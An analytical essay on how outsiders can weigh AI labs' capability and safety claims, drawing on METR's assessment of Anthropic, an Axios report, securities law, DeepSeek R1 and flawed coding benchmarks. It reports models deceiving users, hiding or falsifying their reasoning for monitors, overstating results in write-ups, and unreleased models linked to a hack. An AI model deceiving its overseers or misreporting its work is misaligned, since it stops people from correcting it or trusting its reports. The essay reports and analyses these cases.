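The cancelled launch is better evidence about OpenAI's standards. OpenAI gave up an October release and made the unflattering admission that its new model deceived users more than the old one. But it could keep selling the Astra model it had launched on 3 September, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so it lost roughly a month's sales of a somewhat better product.

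GPT-6.2 Astra came second on Artificial Analysis's general index on 17 November, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, as the tester reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*. Its scores can't confirm anything about GPT-6.1, a different model, but they do suggest a rough upper limit on how capable GPT-6.1 was. OpenAI had told Zeff that it expected its future models to be even more capable, so GPT-6.1 was probably no better than GPT-6.2, which anyone could buy about seven weeks later and which did not lead the field. This limit isn't firm, because training a model to be more cautious can also make it less useful. The release alone also doesn't show that GPT-6.2 was safer. Outsiders would need both models' results on the same alignment tests to judge that.

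### What employees told Axios

*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources. It reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than those they sold, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. The article said recent advances had shocked researchers, and some insiders thought the companies should stop training new models altogether. It also said that the models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

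Twenty-five sources is a lot for a news story, but they are weaker evidence than the number suggests, because colleagues who sit in the same meetings and read the same internal messages are not independent. Suppose each source's testimony has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Twenty-five independent sources would multiply the odds by 1.5^25, or about 25,000, which would settle the matter. If the 25 amount to three independent reports, they multiply the odds by only 1.5^3, or about 3.4, and an outsider who started at a probability of 0.3 ends up at 0.59.

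Mills described the sources as familiar with the internal debates, and some of those who spoke about whether to train new models worked outside the two companies. People familiar with the debates may not have used the models, and the report included no score or named test to support "far more powerful". The report is therefore strong evidence that many people inside the labs were worried, but weaker evidence about how good the models were.

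Employees frightened by a model also have more reason to call a reporter than those who find it ordinary, so two dozen sources can't show what share of the staff agreed. Several sources feared that executives would put profit before safety, and people who want a slowdown have a reason to stress the danger. The sources' financial motives are less clear, because staff who own shares gain if investors believe the company has a great model but lose if investors believe it can never sell that model.

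An anonymous source avoids public embarrassment if the claim turns out to be wrong, although a reporter who knows the source's name can stop trusting them. The sources did take some risk. SB 53, a 2025 California law on advanced AI, protects safety staff who report catastrophic dangers to state or federal authorities or to certain colleagues, but it doesn't cover talking to the press.

Neither company denied having much stronger models. A denial would have been informative because it would have gone against their interest, but a company loses nothing by staying silent about a flattering claim. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even at a cost.

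Other evidence supports the claim about capability. An unreleased version of Claude had just produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Mills also attributed the hacking of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to unreleased models. No lab would choose to demonstrate capability through a hack, so this evidence is not subject to the selection that affects published test scores.

### Delays to training

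Anthropic's spokesperson also told Axios that the company had delayed pretraining for a recent model. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Six days later Amodei wrote in an essay that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the essay.

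News reports described this differently. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) wrote of a delay in training, while CNN's Eadicicco (2026) wrote in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. The difference should matter to outsiders because a company that pauses a release may have a finished model, whose quality is at least open to question. If the company has instead postponed pretraining, the model doesn't exist yet, so the delay can't be evidence of how good it is.

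How strongly the delay signals caution depends on how much Anthropic lost by it. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. But *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news. Shares move for many reasons, and any loss to rivals would take months to appear. Still, if investors reward restraint, a lab that cares little about safety can also show restraint without losing much.

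Earlier in the year, OpenAI stopped some of its frontier training, including some for Astra, for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. It held back larger runs for longer, and restarted one of them on 28 August under new security requirements. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted Anthropic's delay. If so, the delay is better evidence of the company's attitude than OpenAI's pause is, since almost any lab would stop to repair its defences after a hack.

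### METR's view of Anthropic's internal data

METR had much more direct access to the evidence. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed around 15 employees and examined data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

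METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capability index. METR found that scores on it rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

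That result depends on the unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump when Mythos arrived and otherwise no change of pace. The internal models' scores rule out that reading, but a jump combined with faster progress remains possible. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fitted quite well. The distinction matters for forecasts because a jump lifts later models once but doesn't speed up progress in the following year.

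| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate for Anthropic | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range from other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| dprkay's jump followed by faster progress | 1.63 times, plus the jump |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

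METR offered two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals'. METR also guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. By that guess, if the pace has doubled, it would have risen to only about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in computing did not explain the change, but thought other factors had played a larger part in late 2025.

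These figures help in judging the Axios report. By dprkay's reading, Anthropic's index has been rising by about 29 points a year. Dividing by 1.9 gives about 15 points a year before October 2025, close to the rate Epoch AI found for the best public models after April 2024, so the two scales seem comparable. At the new pace, an internal model three months ahead of the company's products would score about 7 points higher, roughly the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Employees could therefore truthfully call an unreleased model far more powerful even if the lab had made no breakthrough beyond its current trend.

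### Access and redactions

METR saw scores for unreleased models, but Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's systems. It could question the company's data and look for inconsistencies, but this is a weaker check than testing the models freely.

Anthropic also had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report. It removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose the removals and whether its findings depended on the missing material.

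Milgrom's sceptical buyers would assume that whatever a seller conceals is unfavourable. That inference is weaker here because METR read the hidden evidence and based its conclusions on it. But readers can't check METR's reasoning, so they have to trust its judgement and independence. METR depends on labs for future access, which gives it a reason to be polite.

METR's record suggests that it isn't lenient with Anthropic. In May METR (2026) reviewed the company's February report on the risk that AI might automate research. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted one missing answer to a staff survey as a "no". METR's November result was also unexpected. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up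 of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Outsiders will struggle to repeat the exercise with public models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published on 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported METR's tests of such models and warned that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

### The August report that understated progress

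METR found that Anthropic had told the public too little about its acceleration in August. The company's safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, contain a threshold for AI-driven progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that, to meet it, one year must bring as much progress as two years would without significant help from AI. Automation, rather than extra staff or computing, must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

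In its public August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

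The public wording was literally accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2. But a reader who saw only "not yet by a factor of 2" could easily have imagined 1.5. A reader who then discounted the claim, assuming companies exaggerate, would have been even further from Anthropic's private estimate.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic has a partial defence, because it thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, and most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by then. METR also agreed that those models posed little risk of catastrophe.

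A company may want to seem ahead or behind, depending on the consequences of the claim. Reports of faster progress may attract customers, whereas crossing its own safety threshold creates new work for the company and invites attention from regulators. Outsiders should therefore be as wary of a figure just below a safety threshold as of a boast before a fundraising round.

### The threshold in Anthropic's share prospectus

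Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, so it had to file a registration statement describing its business and risks. Zinner compares three versions of the statement. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it said that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment, it announced that it had concluded it met the threshold.

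Anthropic based that decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had seen from current ones. The policy allows this because it applies when the company will "observe or expect" the doubling. Waiting for test scores would mean acting after the research that produced the faster models was done. A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold. That statement is compatible with the decision, which was about the pace of the whole company rather than a single model.

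Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages. A quiet disclosure is usually better evidence than a press conference, but the readers of a prospectus are being asked to invest. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the original filing as putting AI that improves AI at the centre of the business plan while playing down the danger. Crossing the threshold is good news to an investor who accepts that plan.

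Anthropic also did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected, or when. METR could not publish some material, including forecasts for future models.

### What a false statement could cost

Anthropic filed its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) under the Securities Act of 1933. Section 11 of that act lets people who bought the shares sue if the statement contained a material falsehood or misled them by leaving out a material fact. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. They can recover up to the fall in the shares' value from the price they paid, or from the offering price if that was lower, minus any loss the company proves had other causes. Directors, signatories and underwriters are also liable unless they show they investigated properly. A wilful falsehood is a crime that carries up to five years in prison.

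Suppose a company sells 100 million shares at $100 each, and the price falls by $20 because a claim proves false. Buyers could demand up to $2 billion. An executive who tells a conference that today's models will soon look laughable runs no comparable risk.

The protection is limited because Section 11 covers the text in force when the registration takes effect, so wording in the 10 November draft counts only if it remained in the final version. Forecasts are also harder to challenge in court than statements of fact. Congress shields many corporate forecasts from private lawsuits but excludes those made in an initial public offering. In *Omnicare* (2015), however, the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion does not become an untrue statement merely because it turns out wrong. It can still mislead if the company omits important facts about how it reached the opinion.

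These penalties therefore make the filing better evidence of what Anthropic believed than of whether it was right. Suppose the probability that a company would report meeting the threshold is 0.9 if it believes it has met it and 0.1 otherwise. If an outsider initially thought there was a 0.3 chance that the company believed this, the filing would raise that chance to 0.27/(0.27 + 0.07), or about 0.79, though the company's forecast could still be wrong.

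Shareholders are also much more likely to sue over a risk that a company left out than over one it mentioned too early. Lawyers therefore prefer to warn early, which may help explain why Anthropic moved from "may imminently meet" to "have met" in eight days. METR's report gave them another reason, because after 5 November anyone could ask why the prospectus made a more cautious claim than the evaluator did.

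SB 53 instead forbids AI developers to make materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risks from their most advanced models or about how they manage those risks. It also forbids developers with annual revenue above $500 million to misrepresent whether they follow their own published safety rules. Statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances are exempt.

Only California's attorney general can seek the fines, which are capped at $1 million per violation. That is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company in the larger group, so the fine alone would do little to deter a lab with billions at stake, though a public case might. The law also doesn't stop a company from boasting that its next model is brilliant. The law is more relevant to a statement like the one in Anthropic's August report, but a prosecutor would struggle to show that "not yet by a factor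 of 2" was misleading when most of the experts involved thought the company had not crossed the threshold.

### Epoch AI's test of research ability

On 7 October Epoch AI reported a result that seems to point the other way. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, it asked two public models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. Despite experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Fable 5 only 2%. The models also overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method.

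Epoch AI's result is compatible with METR's estimate. Epoch AI tested whether a model could replace researchers on one difficult, inventive task, while METR measured how quickly a company's researchers were improving its models with AI's help. AI could speed up a laboratory a great deal by writing code, running experiments and finding mistakes while people still supplied the best ideas. The models also differed, since Anthropic had released Fable 5 in June and METR's data included unreleased models from later months.

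Anthropic's policy makes a similar distinction. Either a doubled pace or a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost would meet its threshold. The company wrote that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to replacing them. Epoch AI's result, which is evidence about replacing researchers, supports that assessment.

There is more tension with an inference from METR's estimate. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) asked how much faster researchers must be working if AI has doubled the pace of progress. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Capability grows through more training computing and through better methods. If better methods normally supply a share m of that growth, and training computing keeps growing at its old pace, then progress doubles only if methods improve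 1 + 1/m times as fast as before. That is 3 times as fast if m is one half, and 2.5 times if m is two thirds.

Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally and experimental computing stays the same, progress rises with the square root of labour. Cotra assumes that methods may need to improve 2 to 3 times as fast, which would require labour to be 4 to 9 times as productive. Because easy ideas run out sooner when research moves faster, she guesses that labour would need to be about 10 times as productive. Anthropic's staff informally report a multiple of about 12.

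A tenfold speed-up is hard to reconcile with models that are poor at inventing methods. If researchers spend a fifth of their time inventing methods and AI doesn't help with that, they can't become more than five times as fast, even if AI does everything else instantly. Either AI helps people have ideas that it wouldn't have had alone, or inventing methods takes less than a tenth of their time, or the tenfold figure is too high. Cotra calls her figure very uncertain, and METR's estimate of a doubled pace doesn't depend on it.

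### Outside auditors

The White House announced on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will therefore choose their auditors before they know the standards. The deadlines implement voluntary commitments that the companies signed in September, so a company that hires a lenient auditor breaks no law.

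An auditor could check claims that customers can't. In August it could have compared Anthropic's public risk report with the private one and asked for "roughly two". It could also confirm the figures that labs have begun to publish about their internal progress. On 4 December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reported Anthropic's pretraining loss over time, after OpenAI had published its own in November. Loss, often expressed as perplexity, falls as a model gets better at predicting text. The curves are more specific than "far more powerful", but outsiders can't recalculate them without the models and the test data. They also leave out what a model learns from reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches it to write code and solve scientific problems.

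How much the audits reveal will depend on their terms. METR took no fee and kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence. An auditor that a lab pays and can replace has more to lose by publicly disagreeing with the lab. If the contract also lets the lab keep the findings private, outsiders will learn only that an audit took place.

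## Capability shown by release: ChatGPT and DeepSeek R1

Once a model is released to the public, outsiders can test it without an auditor or the lab's permission. Two of the most influential AI products, OpenAI's ChatGPT and DeepSeek's R1, arrived with almost no advance publicity, so people judged them mainly by using them. Most of ChatGPT's abilities already existed, but its release brought them to a huge audience. R1's release let outsiders confirm that a Chinese lab had nearly caught up with OpenAI.

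### ChatGPT: old capability in a new form

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) wrote that it had built ChatGPT from a GPT-3.5 model that finished training early that year. It used nearly the same method as for InstructGPT, which developers had been able to use since January. People ranked the model's answers, and further training made it produce more answers like the ones they preferred. For ChatGPT, OpenAI also trained the model on example conversations. VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* covered the chatbot alongside another new GPT-3.5 model, which OpenAI had trained in a similar way.

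*The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023) includes interviews with four of the people who made ChatGPT. John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI, said that ChatGPT scored about the same as earlier models on standard tests but was easier to use. Jan Leike, who led the company's alignment team, said that developers had been able to use the same basic models for almost a year.

OpenAI's staff therefore knew what the model could do, but they greatly underestimated how many people would want it. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel, in an article that Willison (2023) quotes, reported that some employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000. OpenAI's president said ChatGPT reached a million users within five days. *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (Hu, 2023) reported an estimate by the bank UBS of 100 million monthly users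 in January. That figure is approximate because UBS relied on data from an analytics firm.

Many people took this popularity as a sign that OpenAI had made a technical leap. But in January 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said ChatGPT was not a unique breakthrough "far ahead of everyone else", and Fortune (2023) found that AI researchers generally agreed. Anthropic already had an early version of Claude when ChatGPT came out, which supports LeCun's view. Even so, nobody knew until OpenAI launched ChatGPT that a chat window and some extra training could turn a tool for developers into one for everybody.

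Public use also showed what the model was bad at. *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings* describes how users got working code, jokes and a touching letter from Santa Claus from ChatGPT but found that it could not multiply algebraic expressions. OpenAI had warned at launch that the model sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers, and its staff knew that people would find ways around the model's refusals. But Schulman said he had underestimated how much people would probe the model's politics.

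### DeepSeek R1: a model anyone could download

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model like OpenAI's o1, on 20 January 2025. It published the model's weights under a licence that let anyone use and modify them. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) notes that DeepSeek did not publish the training data.

The accompanying paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), compares the model with o1. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's own reports because it had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China.

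| Test | OpenAI o1 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces (competitive programming rating) | 2061 | 2029 |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 61.7% | 53.3% |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 47.0% | 30.1% |

R1 roughly matched o1 at mathematics and competitive programming but knew far fewer obscure facts. Because the weights were public, outsiders could repeat DeepSeek's tests on the model it had released. DeepSeek could not change the copies people had downloaded, as a company can with a model it runs on its own servers. Users could also compare R1 directly with its rivals on LMArena, then called Chatbot Arena. By 24 January, four days after its release, R1 shared first place there with o1 and a Google model in a ranking that adjusted for the length and formatting of answers, which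 can sway voters.

The paper also explained how DeepSeek had trained the model, in enough detail for other labs to try the method. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and a program rewarded the correct ones. DeepSeek then scored each answer against the rest of its group:

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Here r is the answer's reward. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. An experimental version called R1-Zero, trained with this method and an extra reward for correctly formatted answers, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024.

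DeepSeek did not release its training code or the details of how it chose its data. Hugging Face's *Open-R1* describes a project to rebuild the missing parts and check DeepSeek's claims about training. The project's code repository, *Open R1*, includes a section on reproducing DeepSeek's test results, which was much easier than reproducing the training.

Outsiders also could not tell from the weights whether R1 had seen some of the test questions before. DeepSeek removed training texts that shared a run of ten words or symbols with a test question, but conceded that this would miss paraphrases. A Chinese mathematics competition held after the cut-off for the underlying model's training data is a better check. R1 scored 78.8% on it, compared with 67.6% for OpenAI's smaller o1-mini, so leaked answers probably do not explain most of its mathematical ability.

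### What R1 cost

R1's reported cost impressed many people more than its scores did. The figure they usually quoted, about $5.6 million, came from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (December 2024) and was for training V3, the model from which DeepSeek built R1. That training took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, and DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour. A revised version of the R1 paper adds 147,000 hours, or $294,000, for turning V3 into R1, which brings the total to about $5.9 million.

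The computing time DeepSeek reported for V3 is plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas to predict that a model like V3 would need about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to DeepSeek's figure. But the prediction depends on how much text DeepSeek trained the model on, which outsiders cannot determine from the weights.

The total cost of developing R1 is much less certain. DeepSeek said the V3 figure excluded earlier research and experiments, and the figure also leaves out salaries because it is based on the cost of renting chips. Some commentators nevertheless concluded that V3 had cost a fiftieth as much as comparable models. That ratio means little unless the other companies' figures also cover only a final training run. DeepSeek may also have benefited from its rivals' spending, since it found many answers written by OpenAI's models among the web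 pages it used for training. It said it had not included them deliberately.

### The market's delayed reaction

On Monday 27 January, a week after R1's release, Nvidia's shares fell 17%. The Edge Singapore reports that the fall wiped $589 billion off the company's value, the largest one-day loss by any company in US stock market history. The S&P 500 fell 1.5% and the Nasdaq 100 nearly 3%. Nusca (2025) noted that other chipmakers' shares fell by more than 10%.

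The size and timing of the fall are poor measures of how capable R1 was, because investors had already been able to read the cost figure for a month and use the model for a week. They were guessing how cheap models would affect demand for chips, which could have risen or fallen even if R1 was exactly as good as DeepSeek claimed. If the computing needed for a task falls to a tenth, people need half as many chips to do five times as many tasks, but twice as many chips to do 20 times as many.

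### What outsiders gain from general release

Customers use a released model in ways the lab didn't choose, unlike the tests in its announcements. This matters most for rare failures. Suppose a model makes a certain serious mistake once in 10,000 conversations. A hundred testers who each have 20 conversations with it have an 18% chance of seeing the mistake at least once. If 13 million people each have one conversation in a day, they will see it about 1,300 times.

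About 13 million people used ChatGPT each day in early 2023, according to ITIF's *OpenAI's ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok's or Instagram's* (2023). Combined with UBS's figure of 100 million monthly users, this implies that the average user used it on about four days a month. Many people evidently tried ChatGPT out of curiosity, but a lot of them found it useful enough to return. Repeat use is better evidence of quality than a first visit, because returning users already know what they are getting.

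Paying customers give even stronger evidence. Someone who renews a subscription at $20 a month, the price OpenAI was testing that winter, presumably thinks the service is worth at least that much. Outsiders can also use a price to estimate roughly what it costs to use an ability, which they can't do with a record score. Few customers would pay what OpenAI spent on each puzzle to get the o3 preview's best ARC-AGI-1 score. But a low price may mean only that the company is willing to lose money.

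General release also lets outsiders compare a product with its advertising, as they did within days for o3 and Llama 4's Maverick.

### What a released model can hide

A released model is often not the best one its maker has. It may be a cheaper version, as with o3, or it may pass some requests to a weaker model, as Claude Fable 5 did with questions about hacking. A release therefore shows the rough minimum a lab can do, but gives little evidence of the maximum. In the summer of 2022, OpenAI's public products did not reveal that it was about to finish training GPT-4, which it released the following March.

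Even the minimum can be too high if the evidence comes from an old test. SWE-bench Verified was long the standard test of programming ability. OpenAI published it in August 2024 with 500 expert-checked problems from real software projects. A model must change a program's code to fix each problem, and automatic tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) that it would stop reporting scores on the test.

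OpenAI examined 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some automatic tests required a particular name that the problem never mentioned, so they rejected correct fixes. Others checked for features that nobody had asked for.

By that count, about 82 of the 500 problems were faulty. A model that solved all the sound problems and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so the test had little room left to show real improvement.

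Models had also seen some of the answers. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. Each could reproduce the original fix or specific details for at least some of the problems. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve fairly. Those problems were worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score's 6-point rise over the previous six months.

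Independent testing does not solve this problem, because a model that has memorised an answer will give it to any tester. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the test "Flawed". OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, on which its researchers had found fewer signs of leaked answers, but by July 2026 it had withdrawn that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the problems in SWE-bench Pro are broken, including some that accept incomplete fixes. The best score on the test had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the problems are sound, at least 10 of those 80 points must have come from broken ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the tester Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some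 models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

These faults also make Claude Mythos Preview's high score on SWE-bench Pro less informative. The British government's hacking tests don't have these faults, so they remain better evidence of how capable that model was.

### Revenue as evidence

Customers' spending is not a substitute for capability tests, even flawed ones, because it measures something different. Capability is what a model can do, usefulness is how much it helps the people who use it, and demand is how much of it they want at a given price. When ChatGPT launched, its capability was about the same as that of earlier models, but it was much easier to use, and demand grew from a modest number of developers to perhaps 100 million people. It was free at first and brought in no subscription revenue, so sales would not have shown the change.

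When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, podcast host Rob Wiblin used the company's revenue to judge the model. Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had grown from $9 billion at the end of December to $30 billion three months later, which Wiblin considered a good proxy for how much more useful Claude Opus 4.6 had become for real work. He argued that if the past relationship between capability and usefulness continued, Mythos would have a far greater economic impact, and selling it would probably raise annualised revenue to hundreds of billions of dollars. He concluded that Anthropic was giving up a great deal by withholding it.

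A critic replied that Wiblin had not explained where the figure "hundreds of billions" came from. The critic also argued that revenue can't measure economic value while Anthropic and its competitors heavily subsidise their customers' use, and that Anthropic might be building excitement about an unfinished model before selling shares.

Anthropic's later accounts help to test both arguments. Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026) that the company had revenue of $17 billion in that quarter, or $68 billion at an annual rate. Customers could buy Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, throughout the quarter. The annual rate was a little over twice the level Wiblin had cited, but well short of hundreds of billions. This is an imperfect test of his forecast because Fable 5 had restrictions that Mythos Preview lacked and Anthropic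 was short of computing power.

Anthropic's revenue growth also slowed, from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, even though METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had before late 2025. This suggests that revenue growth is a poor proxy for improvement in the models.

The accounts also weaken the critic's point about subsidies. Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Some customers may have paid much less than their own use cost, but together they covered about 97% of Anthropic's operating costs even in the third quarter, and many must have valued the service at more than they paid. Anthropic's revenue is good evidence that people found its models useful, though not of how much better each new model was.

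### Do programmers produce more?

Programming is the best field for studying how capable models affect finished work, because programmers were among the first to use them heavily and software projects have detailed records. Two studies from 2026 measured different stages of software development.

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (July 2026), He and colleagues followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise, which is some evidence that quality held up. But developers told to produce more changes can split their work into smaller ones, and changes that do no harm may still add little value.

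The other study, by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026). Downloads did not rise to match.

One explanation is that writing code is only part of making software. Suppose coding takes up a share s of the time needed for a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, but people still plan, review and test as slowly as before. Releases then become 1/(1 − s + s/2.8) times as frequent. For a 30% rise, s has to be about 0.36, or just over a third of the time. Developers may also have used AI for many small changes or for projects they never finished.

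Neither explanation implies that the models are bad at programming. A model can write excellent code for a team that can't review code any faster than before. The downloads suggest that demand is limited too, because people have only so much use for new software.
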